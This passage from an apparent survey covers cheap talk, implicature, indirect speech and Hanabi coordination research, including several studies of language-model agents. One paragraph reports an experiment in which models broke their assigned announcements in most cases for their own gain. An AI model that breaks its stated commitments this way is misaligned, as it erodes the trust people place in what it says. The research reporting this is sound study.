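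The Stag Hunt reverses the two highest rewards, so mutual cooperation gives each player 5 and defecting against a cooperator gives the defector 3. A speaker whose promise convinces the listener therefore has a good reason to keep it. But even a speaker who plans to defect would like the listener to cooperate, because this raises the speaker's reward from 1 to 3. The promise can help the players coordinate, but it doesn't prove that the speaker had decided to cooperate when making it.

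Even a threat made only in words can be informative if it carries a risk. Trager argues in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* that a diplomatic threat may also damage relations between two states on other matters. A state that cares little about the dispute has less reason to take that risk, so the threat gives its rival some evidence that it cares.

People don't follow these models exactly. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) cites experiments in which senders revealed more than the theory predicts. Some receivers trusted messages too much even though they knew the sender's incentives, and others were too cautious.

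### Round prices on eBay

Every seller would like to appear unwilling to cut the price, so cheap talk about bargaining strength can work only if some sellers have a reason to admit weakness. Shops that advertise closing-down sales admit weakness to attract buyers. Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019), in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, found a subtler example on eBay, where items listed at multiples of $100 received offers 8–12% lower than other items but were 15–25% more likely to sell. A round price is cheap talk because the seller could just as easily choose a nearby price that isn't round.

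This trade-off suits some sellers better than others. Suppose a precise price brings $100 with a 20% chance of a sale, and a round one brings $90 with a 24% chance. If keeping the item is worth *v* to the seller, the expected gain is 0.20(100 − *v*) with the precise price and 0.24(90 − *v*) with the round one. The round price is better for sellers who value the item at less than $40, and the precise price is better for those who value it at more, so neither group gains by imitating the other.

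Backus and colleagues examined 10.5 million listings of collectibles from 2012 and 2013, with asking prices between $50 and $550. Sellers who used round prices were more willing to settle. They were more likely to accept a given offer, and they made less aggressive counteroffers when they refused one. Buyers seemed to understand this, since round-priced items attracted more offers and did so sooner. The researchers couldn't observe buyers' beliefs, so they inferred them from how buyers searched and whether they bargained or paid the asking price.

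Round-priced items might also have been worse in ways that buyers could see and the researchers couldn't. To check this, Backus and colleagues used British listings that also appeared on eBay's American site, which converted the prices into dollars. £200 is a round price, but its dollar equivalent usually isn't. If British and American buyers notice the same flaws in an item, a difference in their reactions must come from the price's roundness. The comparison showed that roundness affected buyers. It also seems to matter outside eBay, since houses in Illinois listed at round prices sold for less than those at nearby precise prices.

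### Language models as senders and receivers

Messages can change how language models play even if the receiver doesn't believe them. For example, writing a message might influence the writer, or any extra text in the prompt might affect the next move. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) ran 19,200 ten-round games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt. Small versions of Gemma 2, Granite 3.3, Qwen 2.5 and Falcon 3 each played against a copy of the same model. In half of the 19,200 games, the agents sent each other a short sentence before every move.

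Agents changed their move from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. Qwen and Granite account for most of this drop, because they switched more than 90% of the time without messages. Messages also raised cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma from 59% to 82%. Agents were told not to reveal their plans, so this doesn't show that they trusted each other's promises.

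To isolate the receiver's reaction, Lorè and colleagues replayed games with only the latest message changed. They calculated how likely the receiver was to switch moves, compared with a replay that had no message. The partner's real message reduced switching by 12.9 percentage points for Qwen and 4.4 for Falcon, but didn't reduce it for Gemma or Granite. Unrelated text beginning "The sky is blue" reduced it by 7.4 points for Qwen and 4.8 for Falcon, so Falcon may have been reacting to the presence of text rather than to what its partner wrote. When the researchers presented the same text as a message from the partner, switching increased in all four models.

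In another test, the partner announced either that it would pursue the mutually beneficial outcome or that it would go for its own highest score. The models' reactions to the message depended on what the partner had just done. Gemma was 11.9 points more likely to switch after the selfish message than after the friendly one if the partner had just cooperated, but 24.3 points less likely if it had just defected. These figures don't show whether the models believed the message, because a model can switch towards cooperation or away from it.

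Whether a receiver should believe a promise depends partly on how often senders keep their word. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in six one-shot games with three to five players. They told each model what it and the other players had publicly announced, then asked for its private choice. The models broke their announcements in 56.6% of cases on average, from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. They took 72.9% of the opportunities to benefit themselves without hurting the group, and 38.4% of those to benefit at the group's expense. GPT-5.1 rated the reasoning behind 20,428 broken announcements, and for most models, most of that reasoning showed little awareness of breaking a promise.

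Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements, so no model had chosen to make a promise. That made the comparison between models fair, but it doesn't show how reliable their voluntary promises are. The models might make promises mainly when they intend to keep them, or mainly when they hope to exploit someone.

The experiment did not directly test whether receivers believe promises, but the Volunteer's Dilemma gives a clue. In this game, a volunteer gets $0, while everyone else gets $1 if somebody volunteers and loses $5 if nobody does. Suppose a model and one other player have both announced that they will volunteer. The model gains on average by backing out only if the other player is more than 83% likely to keep the promise. In the games with two choices, models took over 70% of the opportunities to profit by breaking a promise, assuming the others kept theirs. Models that backed out in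 the Volunteer's Dilemma therefore acted as if they could rely on others' promises while breaking their own. They may not have considered that the others could do the same. The Diner's Dilemma, in which players split a restaurant bill, gives no such clue because a player gains by ordering the expensive dish whatever the others do.

In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) looked at receivers more directly. Pairs of agents running on GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 or DeepSeek-V3 exchanged messages of ten numbers before choosing a move. The researchers told the agents to communicate in some games and to write random numbers in others. In a third set of games, a computer program supplied the random numbers. The researchers then tested whether an agent's move depended on the most frequent number in the message it received.

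| Source of the numbers | Combinations where moves depended on the message (one-shot games) |
|---|---|
| Agents told to communicate | 21 of 60 |
| Agents told to write random numbers | 23 of 57 |
| Computer program | 0 of 53 |

Each combination was a model, a game, a pair of personalities (cooperative or selfish) and a number format. Chance alone would produce about three positive results per row. Agents' moves thus varied with numbers other agents wrote, even when nobody had asked those agents to communicate.

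The agents didn't share a code for their intentions. Those told to communicate often repeated a number from the game's payoffs. In GPT-4o's most common Stag Hunt exchange, the cooperative agent sent a row of 4s, the reward for mutual cooperation, and the selfish agent sent a row of 3s, the reward for defecting against a cooperator. This exchange occurred 18 times, and the cooperative agent then cooperated nine times and defected nine times. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, one agent sent the start of the Fibonacci sequence, and the other continued it correctly and then defected.

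The receiver test has a gap. The second agent saw the first agent's numbers before writing its own, and both saw the whole exchange before they moved. The first agent's message could therefore have influenced both the reply and the first agent's move, which would link that move to the reply even if the first agent ignored it. The computer's random numbers don't rule this out, because they weren't replies to anything. Buscemi and colleagues could check by counting only the second agent's moves, since the first agent wrote its message before the second did anything.

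## Implied meaning and the assumption of cooperation

When a seller says "I would rather not go below 80", many buyers would conclude that a lower price is possible, even though the seller hasn't said so. If 80 were the limit, the seller could have stated that. Philosophers call meaning conveyed in this way, beyond the literal words, "implicature".

Grice, who analysed meaning in terms of intention, explained implicature, or implied meaning, by a "cooperative principle". People in a conversation expect one another to contribute what its accepted purpose requires at that point. Under this principle Grice placed four kinds of maxim: give enough information but not too much (quantity), be truthful (quality), be relevant (relation) and be clear (manner). In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she says "I have to work".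 Her words don't literally answer his question, but if Alan assumes that they are relevant, he can conclude that she isn't going.

Other implicatures depend on what the speaker could have said instead. Suppose someone asks a teacher whether all the students passed, and the teacher says "Some passed". Asher and Lascarides (2013), in *Strategic conversation*, set out the listener's reasoning. The listener assumes that the teacher is truthful and wants to answer the question. "All of them passed" would have answered it, so the teacher must not have said this because they didn't believe it. If the teacher knows the results, then some students failed. The teacher can cancel the implicature by adding "in fact, all of them did".

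### The rational speech act model

The rational speech act model, which Frank and Goodman introduced in 2012, turns this reasoning into a calculation. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, describe its three steps. The first is an imaginary literal listener, who hears an utterance *u* and rules out every state of the world *s* in which it is false:

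L₀(*s* | *u*) ∝ P(*s*) · T(*u*, *s*).

P(*s*) is the probability of the state before anyone speaks, and T is 1 if the utterance is true in that state and 0 if it is false. The sign ∝ means the results still have to be rescaled to add up to 1.

The second step is a speaker who knows the true state and prefers utterances that would lead the literal listener to it:

S₁(*u* | *s*) ∝ exp(α · [log L₀(*s* | *u*) − C(*u*)]).

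C(*u*) is the effort of producing the utterance. The rationality parameter α determines how strictly the speaker keeps to the best option. When α is 1 and all utterances take the same effort, the speaker chooses each one in proportion to L₀(*s* | *u*). The third step is a pragmatic listener, who works backwards from the speaker's choice:

L₁(*s* | *u*) ∝ P(*s*) · S₁(*u* | *s*).

Suppose a buyer thinks a seller's floor is equally likely to be firm at 80 or flexible. "I cannot go below 80" is literally true only if the floor is firm, while "I would rather not go below 80" is true in both cases. With α at 1, the model gives these probabilities.

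| | "I cannot" | "I would rather not" |
|---|---|---|
| Literal listener thinks the seller is flexible | 0 | 0.50 |
| Firm seller says this | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Flexible seller says this | 0 | 1 |
| Pragmatic listener thinks the seller is flexible | 0 | 0.75 |

For the firm seller, "I cannot" is twice as good as the hedge, because it makes the literal listener certain of the truth instead of half certain. The firm seller therefore uses the hedge only a third of the time. The flexible seller always uses it, having nothing else true to say. When the buyer hears the hedge, the probability of flexibility is

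(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × ⅓) = 0.75.

A stricter speaker would make the hedge more informative. With α at 2, the firm seller uses it only a fifth of the time, and the probability of flexibility rises to 0.83. The buyer's earlier beliefs matter too. As Scontras and colleagues point out, a listener can draw an implicature and still think it is probably false. If the buyer had been 90% sure the floor was firm, the hedge would raise the probability of flexibility only from 0.10 to 0.25.

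### A seller who may lie

The speaker in this model cannot lie. A literal listener who hears a false utterance assigns probability 0 to the true state, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so the utterance is never worthwhile, however much effort it saves. But a flexible seller has an obvious reason to say, falsely, "I cannot go below 80". The next table shows what the buyer should believe if the flexible seller sometimes says this and the firm seller speaks as before.

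| How often the flexible seller says "I cannot" | Probability of flexibility after "I would rather not" | Probability of flexibility after "I cannot" |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.75 | 0 |
| 1 time in 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 1 time in 2 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| 2 times in 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 9 times in 10 | 0.23 | 0.57 |

When the rate of lying is two in three, the buyer learns nothing from either remark. At higher rates, the inference reverses and the hedge becomes a sign of a firm seller.

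The main objection to using the model on opponents is that, by default, it gives the speaker the same interests as the listener. Zheng, Li and Beaver (2025) make this point in *Strategic Dialogue Assessment* and note that the assumption fails in an interrogation. They add that someone also has to list the possible states, which is hard outside simple examples. A real seller might be firm only until Friday, or flexible on delivery but not on price.

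The mathematics doesn't require a cooperative speaker, so a modeller can give the seller other goals. Suppose the flexible seller wants the buyer to believe that the floor is firm and doesn't mind lying. A literal listener would be certain that the floor is firm after "I cannot" and half certain after the hedge, so the flexible seller says "I cannot" two times in three, exactly as the firm seller does. The opponent is now realistic, but the result is babbling, and the buyer is back at 0.50 whatever the seller says.

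### Implicature without shared goals

Asher and Lascarides deny that listeners need to assume shared goals in order to recognise an implicature. Their main example is the cross-examination of a defendant named Bronston, who had just denied having any Swiss bank accounts. The prosecutor asked whether he had ever had one. Bronston replied, "The company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich." This was true, but it implied that Bronston had never had a personal account, which was false. A court convicted him of perjury, but the Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the prosecutor should have asked a follow-up question.

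The prosecutor believed that Bronston had had an account, so he had no reason to think Bronston was trying to give a true and informative answer. On a strictly Gricean view, he should have treated the reply like a random fact about Bronston's height. But he took it as a "no", as most people would. Asher and Lascarides explain this by coherence, arguing that listeners connect a reply to the question before it if they reasonably can, whatever they think of the speaker's motives. *Does It Matter What Is Said and Who Said It?* makes the similar point that a listener who recognises a lie still understands what the liar implied.

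Asher and Lascarides distinguish three levels of cooperation. A speaker can respect the literal meanings of words, give the kind of reply a cooperative speaker would give, or adopt the other person's goals. Bronston did the first two. *Indirect answers and cooperation*, a commentary on Asher and Lascarides's earlier work, argues that they gave up on cooperation too hastily, since people with opposed interests still have to cooperate linguistically. The disagreement is partly about what to call cooperation, because Asher and Lascarides's own account keeps the first two levels.

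They also distinguish an implicature's safety from its credibility, which a suspicious listener might confuse. An implicature is "safe" if the speaker can't plausibly deny having committed to it, and credible if the listener has good reason to believe it. If Bronston had said "Only my company had an account", the implied "no" would still have been false, but it would have been safe, because he couldn't later have admitted to a personal account without contradicting himself.

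To test whether an implicature is safe, the listener should consider how the speaker could have said the same thing outright. In one model, a prosecutor who treats Bronston's reply as an answer gains 2 if Bronston is not trying to mislead him and loses 2 if he is. If the prosecutor treats the reply as no answer, he gains and loses nothing. If *p* is the probability that Bronston is misleading him, accepting the answer is worth 2 − 4*p* on average, so the prosecutor should accept it when *p* is below 0.5.

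Suppose *p* is 0.3, which makes accepting the answer worth 0.8. The prosecutor then notices that Bronston could have said "no". If a straightforward witness would have said "no" three times in four, and a misleading witness would never have said it, the absence of a plain "no" raises *p* to 0.63. Accepting the answer is now worth −0.53, so the prosecutor should ask again.

A buyer who hears "I would rather not go below 80" can also ask whether 80 is really the lowest price. The answer settles what the seller is committed to, but it may not help the buyer decide what to believe. A witness who gives a false answer under oath risks prison, while a seller who falsely says "yes, that's my lowest" usually risks very little. Asher and Lascarides left credibility aside, noting that it depends on how far the two sides' interests overlap. Their reply to the objection therefore explains how the buyer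 understands the hedge, but not how much to trust it.

### Offers that a speaker can deny

Speakers sometimes choose an implicature because they can deny it. In *The logic of indirect speech*, Pinker, Nowak and Lee (2008) asked why people veil bribes, threats and sexual advances when plain words would be clearer. They imagined a driver who has run a red light and doesn't know whether the police officer is corrupt. The driver can say nothing, offer $50 openly, or suggest that it might be best to "take care of it here". Suppose a ticket costs $200, an arrest for bribery costs $2,000 and half of all officers are honest. Saying nothing then costs the driver $200, while an open offer costs $1,025 on average. The hint costs $125 on average if corrupt officers accept the $50 and honest ones write the ticket but don't make an arrest.

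| | Corrupt officer | Honest officer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| Offer the bribe openly | $50 | $2,000 | $1,025 |
| Hint at the bribe | $50 | $200 | $125 |

If the driver can't hint, he or she should offer a bribe only if fewer than about 8% of officers are honest. A hint is better because a corrupt officer can accept it, while an honest one can't prove that it was a bribe. This works only if corrupt officers respond to vaguer wording than honest officers need for an arrest. If both kinds of officer were equally likely to act on any given wording, and that likelihood rose linearly with how direct the wording was, a hint would never be the best choice.

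Pinker and colleagues conclude that indirect speech can't be purely cooperative, because a driver who hints at a bribe is using the implicature against an honest officer's goals. In *Rationales for Indirect Speech*, Lee and Pinker call such a speaker strategic. The speaker wants deniability because the hearer might be cooperative or antagonistic. A flexible seller is in a similar position. "I would rather not go below 80" invites a friendly buyer to propose 75, but a hostile buyer can't claim that the seller has already offered it.

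However, the hedge protects the seller less than the hint protects the driver. An honest officer needs evidence that would stand up in court, but a hostile buyer who merely suspects that the seller is flexible can hold out for a lower price. Deniability is more useful to the seller when the danger is what others could prove, for example if the buyer might quote the offer to a rival or to the seller's boss. According to *Communication and deniability*, people can in theory always deny an implied meaning, but some denials are far more credible than others.

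People hint even when the meaning is obvious. Pinker and colleagues explain that both people can understand a hint without its meaning becoming common knowledge. If Harry invites Sally up to see his etchings and she declines, both know what he meant, but Sally may think that Harry considers her naive, and Harry may think that she considers him obtuse. They can therefore carry on as friends, which would be much harder if he had asked her plainly. Two negotiators could similarly ignore a failed hint and return to their earlier positions.

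Listeners do seem to allow for speakers who deny what they implied. In *Speakers Use Indirect Language to Pursue Their Own Goals* (Gotzner and Scontras, 2026), participants learned about one speaker who denied an implied meaning and another who confirmed it. They then rated whether remarks such as "the CV is not good" meant that the CV was bad. Participants read clearly less into the remarks of the speaker who had denied the implied meaning.

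Gotzner and Scontras also expected the meaning of "not good" to shift further towards "bad" than "not bad" shifts towards "good", but only for the loophole speaker. They found this pattern, though the evidence for it is weaker. The difference was 0.31 for the loophole speaker and 0.07 for the other speaker on the scale of their statistical model, and the ranges of uncertainty overlap widely.

### Language models and implied meaning

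Most tests of language models use speakers who have no particular reason to mislead. In *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models via Implicature Recognition*, Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026) collected 271 implicatures, each paired with a remark that cancels it. In one example, Bo offers to help, and Aya answers that Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks. The answer implies that Bo could buy them, until Aya adds that Cai must have got around to it by now. A model counts as recognising the implicature if it assigns the implied belief a higher probability than its negation, and as recognising the cancellation if that probability then falls, even slightly.

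The strongest models, such as GPT-5.4 Thinking, matched people on inferences from "some" to "not all" and on implied causes in newspaper articles. But on 50 implicatures from real telephone conversations, models did little or no better than chance. In one, "We're close to the golf course" implied that the speaker's family played golf near home. Models were also worse than people at recognising when an implicature had been cancelled, especially in natural conversation. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues found that models could often pick the implied belief without seeing the context or the remark, so some of their successes may reflect general knowledge about what is likely. A negotiating agent that relied on such knowledge might assume that sellers are usually flexible, and so appear to understand a hedge it had ignored.

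Indirect requests and offers often take the form of questions. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) kept the wording of each question fixed and varied the situation. When a timid guest asks a host beside an open window "Don't you feel cold?", the guest probably wants the window closed. Models chose among five interpretations, each plausible in some situation. On 400 hard examples, OpenAI's o3 scored highest of the models, at 67%, while people scored 88%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 65% and GPT-5 scored 62%. Asking for explanations made little difference to most models' scores. The paper's introduction gives a best score of 76%, for GPT-4o, but its detailed results give that model 62%.

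These scores are out of date, since all twelve models date from 2025 or earlier. Arai and Ren also chose the hard examples partly because models had disagreed with people about them, which makes the gap larger than it would be in ordinary conversation. The errors are still instructive. When an older sibling asked a younger one struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?", people understood an offer of help. A model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." In a negotiation, the same mistake would mean reading a goodwill offer as an insult.

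### A test with opposed interests

At least one test uses speakers with opposed interests. Zheng and colleagues took cross-examinations from three American criminal trials: those of the West Memphis Three, O. J. Simpson and the Enron executives Lay and Skilling. Three annotators judged about 800 turns, recording whether each answer helped or harmed the witness's side, whether it was irrelevant, unclear or untruthful, and whether it contradicted earlier testimony. Twelve language models then did the same task.

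The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Models agreed well with people about whether an answer was irrelevant (0.80) or untruthful (0.93), although such violations were rare, which made high agreement easier. On whether an answer helped or harmed the witness, the models' average agreement with people was only 0.14, compared with 0.59 among the annotators. Larger models did better, but versions that reasoned at length before answering generally showed no improvement and were worse at identifying how an answer harmed the witness.

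Hedging caused some of the difficulty. When a prosecutor asked an expert witness how many courts had refused to accept him as an expert, he admitted to one case in which a line of testimony "was rejected". In bargaining terms, this was a hedged concession, and it damaged him. One model first classed the answer as damaging, then reversed its judgment several times and concluded that it had helped him because he was "controlling the damage".

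The models in this test date from 2024 to mid-2025, so these scores are also out of date. *PragReST* (2026) describes an attempt to improve on them by training a model to reason counterfactually about language. In an exploratory test on the courtroom material, the training seemed to help the model recognise when an answer hurt the speaker, but it didn't improve every part of the assessment.

A courtroom also differs from a negotiation. Zheng and colleagues chose trials because one side must lose, and they excluded negotiations, where interests partly overlap. Their models judged the exchange from outside and didn't have to decide whether to believe the witness. Researchers could test that decision with the seller example by telling a model how often flexible sellers lie, giving it the hedge, and comparing its estimate of the seller's flexibility with the calculated one.

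## Conventions that partners do not share

When a signal between rivals fails, the receiver may have misunderstood it, or may have understood it and suspected a lie. Cooperative games remove that suspicion because every player gets the same reward, so nobody gains by deceiving a partner. Researchers can then study what happens when honest players follow different conventions, in Lewis's sense of practices that could have been different and worked just as well.

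Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrated the problem with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one without talking, and both get 1 point if they pull the same lever and nothing otherwise. If the levers look alike, the strangers match one time in ten. Now suppose matching on one particular lever is worth only 0.9 points. Choosing at random among the other nine earns an average of 1/9 of a point, or about 0.11, so the strangers should both pull the worse lever because it is the only one they can both single out.

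Agents that train together instead settle on one of the better levers and collect a full point every time, but each then fails with a partner that settled on a different lever. Researchers call a test with the partner from training (or a copy) self-play, and a test with an independently made partner cross-play. Coordinating with a new partner without practice is called zero-shot coordination.

### Private codes in Hanabi

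Much of this research uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. In the two-player version, each player holds five cards from a deck of 50, which has five colours and cards numbered 1 to 5. Together they build a stack in each colour, in ascending order, and score a point for each card, up to 25. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. A hint names a colour or a number and identifies every matching card in the partner's hand. Each hint uses one of eight shared tokens, and a discard recovers one. The players also share three lives. They lose one whenever somebody plays a card that doesn't fit, and the game ends when they lose the third.

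Hints are scarce in Hanabi, so players do better if a hint conveys more than its literal meaning. An agent training by self-play controls both seats and repeats whatever raises the joint score. If it happens to hint "blue" in one seat just before discarding a useless card in the other, training strengthens both habits, and eventually "blue" means "discard". Any other colour would have worked equally well, and nothing in the training favours a code that an outsider could guess. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu et al., 2022) calls such arbitrary conventions "handshakes".

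Hu and colleagues found that agents trained with a leading self-play method averaged 23.97 points with their training partners but only 2.52 with agents that had trained separately by the same method. One agent hinted the fifth colour to tell its partner to discard its first card, while another took the same hint as an instruction to play its second card.

### Other-play

Other-play changes the training so that arbitrary codes stop working. It uses the game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling the game that leave its rules and rewards unchanged. In Hanabi, these are swaps of the colours. At the start of each training game, each player gets its own random relabelling, so a card that one player sees as blue may look red to the other. A player that hints "blue" to mean "discard" can no longer rely on its partner seeing a blue hint. Training therefore favours strategies that work whichever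 colours the partner sees.

In symbols, the agent looks for the strategy π that maximises

average over φ of *J*(π₁, φ(π₂)),

where *J* is the expected score, π₁ and π₂ are the strategy's instructions for the two seats, and φ is a random relabelling. Ordinary self-play maximises *J*(π₁, π₂). In the lever game, relabelling shuffles the nine better levers, so a favourite among them matches the partner's only one time in nine. No relabelling can swap the 0.9 lever with one that pays 1, so other-play chooses it.

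Hu and colleagues tried other-play alone and with an extra training task of predicting whether a card was playable, discardable or unknown.

| Training | Score with training partner | Score with separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play with extra task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The gain in cross-play barely lowered the score with the training partner. The researchers also asked 20 members of a board-game club, who knew Hanabi but weren't experts, to play with two agents. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. That self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in the random starting point of their training, so how well it played with similar agents was a poor guide to how well it would play with people.

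Other-play removes only the codes that depend on breaking a symmetry. An agent can still use a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", because swapping colours never changes that rule, and one of the agents did so. Cui and colleagues add that the method requires knowing the symmetries in advance, and that finding them is computationally hard.

Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, found a further gap in a two-round lever game. If the players match in the first round, they can match again by both repeating their choice or both switching. The two plans score equally well under other-play, so separately trained agents may adopt different ones. If one agent repeats and the other switches, they fail in the second round despite having matched in the first.

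### Off-belief learning

Some of the same researchers proposed a different remedy in *Off-Belief Learning* (2021), which controls what an agent may infer from its partner's past moves instead of scrambling the labels as other-play does. The agent interprets those moves as if a fixed strategy had produced them, whatever the partner's real reasons were.

At level 1, the fixed strategy chooses at random among the legal moves. A random player has no reason to hint "blue", so the hint tells the agent which cards are blue and practically nothing else. To enforce this during training, the method replaces the real hidden cards with imaginary ones, drawn as if a random player had made all the earlier moves, and evaluates the agent's next move on that imaginary deal. Even if blue hints usually come before useless cards in the real games, the imaginary deals don't contain this pattern, so the agent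 can't learn to rely on it. The agent still assumes that future moves will follow the strategy it is learning, so it can plan ahead.

At level 2, the agent interprets past moves as if a level-1 player had made them. Level-1 players tend to hint about cards that their partner can play, because literal information about those cards is most useful. A level-2 agent can therefore start to treat a hint as a sign that a card is playable. Level 3 builds on level 2 in the same way. This series of levels resembles the rational speech act model, which also starts from a literal listener.

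"Off-Belief Learning" proves that training runs with the same fixed strategy all arrive at the same result. Two designers who use the method with the same fixed strategy therefore don't need to agree on a code. In Hanabi, the method's first level scored 20.92 out of 25 without relying on conventions, so literal hints and careful counting are enough to earn most of the points.

### The convention gap

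A drop in score with a new partner shows that two agents had different conventions, but it doesn't show where they used them. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) proposed a more direct measure. Whenever a player plays a card, a program calculates the exact probability that the play will fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. The convention gap is the average of these probabilities minus the share of plays that fail.

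In the worked example, hints have shown that a card is red or blue and has a number from 2 to 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 will fit. After subtracting the visible cards, eight possible cards remain: one each of the red 2, 3, 4 and 5, one blue 2, two blue 4s and one blue 5. Three of the eight fit, so the literal probability of failure is 5/8, or 62.5%. If players who took this risk failed only 20% of the time, the gap between the literal probability and their actual failure rate would be 42.5 percentage points.

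*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) used the measure to compare people with the five levels of off-belief agents. The human data came from 425 games on a public website.

| Players | Average literal risk | Actual failures | Convention gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | 1.57 |
| Level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | 12.40 |
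| Level 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | 16.91 |
| Level 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | 19.88 |
| Level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | 21.68 |
| Humans | 31.4% | 5.3% | 26.16 |

The higher levels played cards that looked riskier than level 1's, yet they failed less often. People took still greater literal risks and failed about 5% of the time. Fukushima and colleagues calculated that people would have failed 15.6% of the time if they had always played the card with the lowest literal risk, so they were clearly using something besides the literal hints.

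If the deck is fair and a player uses only what the game has shown, a positive gap proves that the partner's choice of moves carried information beyond its literal content, but not that the players share a convention. A partner who likes to hint playable cards provides such information without any agreement. In one simulation, a receiver that played whatever card its partner had hinted reached a gap of 15.5 points. The website's records also can't rule out chat between the players. Its community publishes and teaches a system of conventions, so the human figure comes from trained players and is probably higher than it would be among casual ones.

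### A hint about a different card

People and level-5 agents shared their most common convention, that a colour hint means "play this card". When level-5 agents played a card immediately after a colour hint on it, the literal risk was 41.1%, but they failed only 0.8% of the time, a gap of 40.3 points. The gap for people was 40.9 points.

The literal risk and the actual failure rate differed most when the partner's hint was about another card. In 193 cases, people played a card they had received no hints about, immediately after a colour hint on a different one. The literal risk was 69.6%, but they failed 5.7% of the time. Hanabi players call the convention behind such plays a finesse. For example, a player might give a hint about a 2 before the matching 1 is on the table. The partner infers that the missing 1 is in an agreed position in their own hand, and plays the card there without having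 seen it or received a hint about it.

Plays immediately after a colour hint on another card made up 2.64% of human plays but only 0.28% of level 5's. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that the structure of off-belief learning may be responsible. Each level interprets a hint as if the level below had given it, and level 1 gives hints only for their literal content. Unless some level starts using a hint on one card to convey something about another, higher levels can't develop the convention. People learned the finesse from other players, so they didn't have to discover it step by step. Even pairs who had played only one recorded game together had a gap of 23.6 points.

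Imitating people did not teach a network the finesse either. Fukushima and Puphal trained a network to copy the moves in 1,700 human games and paired it with a level-5 agent. It learned to play a card after a colour hint on that card, but when the hint was on another card, its gap was about −6 points, compared with 61 for people. When it played its newest card without a hint on that card, the play failed 95.5% of the time. It had apparently learned that people sometimes make this play, but not when they make it. The partner didn't use finesses, which made the test harder, but a network that had copied level-5 agents did much better with the same partner. Networks trained on more games also copied their source more faithfully, so a larger sample of human games might have helped.

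### Why a larger gap does not mean a better score

The gap measures how much better a play turns out than the literal information would predict. An agent that plays only cards it is certain about has a gap of zero and never loses a life. People had a larger gap than level-5 agents but scored lower, averaging 18.52 points to the agents' 24.16. The human average counts games that ended on a third mistake as 0, but Fukushima and colleagues found that it rises only to 20.3 if players keep their points in those games.

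A convention's share of the gap also doesn't show how much it adds to the score. When Fukushima and Puphal stopped level-5 agents from playing a card immediately after a colour hint on it, the average score fell only from 24.10 to 22.07, because the agents played many of the same cards a turn later, still relying on the hint. Forbidding them to play such cards until they also had a number hint lowered the score by 5.77 points.

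Relying on a convention that the partner doesn't share can be worse than having none. Two level-1 agents scored 21.09 together, but a level-1 agent and a level-5 agent scored 19.33. The level-1 agent gave colour hints only to tell its partner a card's colour, but the level-5 agent often played the hinted card at once, as it would have with a copy of itself, and failed 13.3% of the time.

People make the same mistake. Fukushima and colleagues analysed an older experiment in which people played with one of three programs, called Intentional, Full and Outer. Intentional chose hints to get the person to take particular actions. Full did this too, and also checked the person's hints for similar intentions. Outer gave informative hints without considering how the person might interpret them.

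| Program | Literal risk of the person's plays | Actual failures | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | 24.1 |
| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | 20.2 |
| Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | 6.2 |

People took about the same literal risks with all three programs, treating each hint as a suggestion. When they played a card directly after a hint from Outer, they failed 30.8% of the time, compared with about 8% after a hint from either of the others. The difference also appeared when the same person played with more than one program, so it doesn't just reflect who got which partner.

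### Cat and Dog

Hanabi requires memory, planning and communication, so it can be hard to tell why two players failed. Hayler and colleagues tested language models on nine simpler games, including Cat and Dog, the guessing game with the light described earlier. Both players get 10 points if the receiver names the animal the sender sees, and lose 10 if the guess is wrong. The sender can also give up 5 points to remove the wall between them, which lets the receiver see the animal, or end the game for a reward of 1. The receiver can decline to guess and get 0.5.

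If *p* is the probability that the receiver uses the sender's code, a light followed by a guess is worth

10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10.

If there is no reason to prefer either code, *p* is ½ and the average result is 0. Removing the wall always yields 10 − 5 = 5, so the sender should use the light only if the receiver is more than 75% likely to share the code. A receiver who sees a light and can't tell which code is in use should not guess.

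In the failed round between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, both models found reasons to be more confident than this. Gemini wrote that there was "no inherent reason to prefer one over the other", but then decided that an action usually stands for the first option, the cat, and sent the signal to avoid the cost of removing the wall. GPT-5.2 treated the light as an active warning, which made the dog seem the natural reading, and never considered declining to guess.

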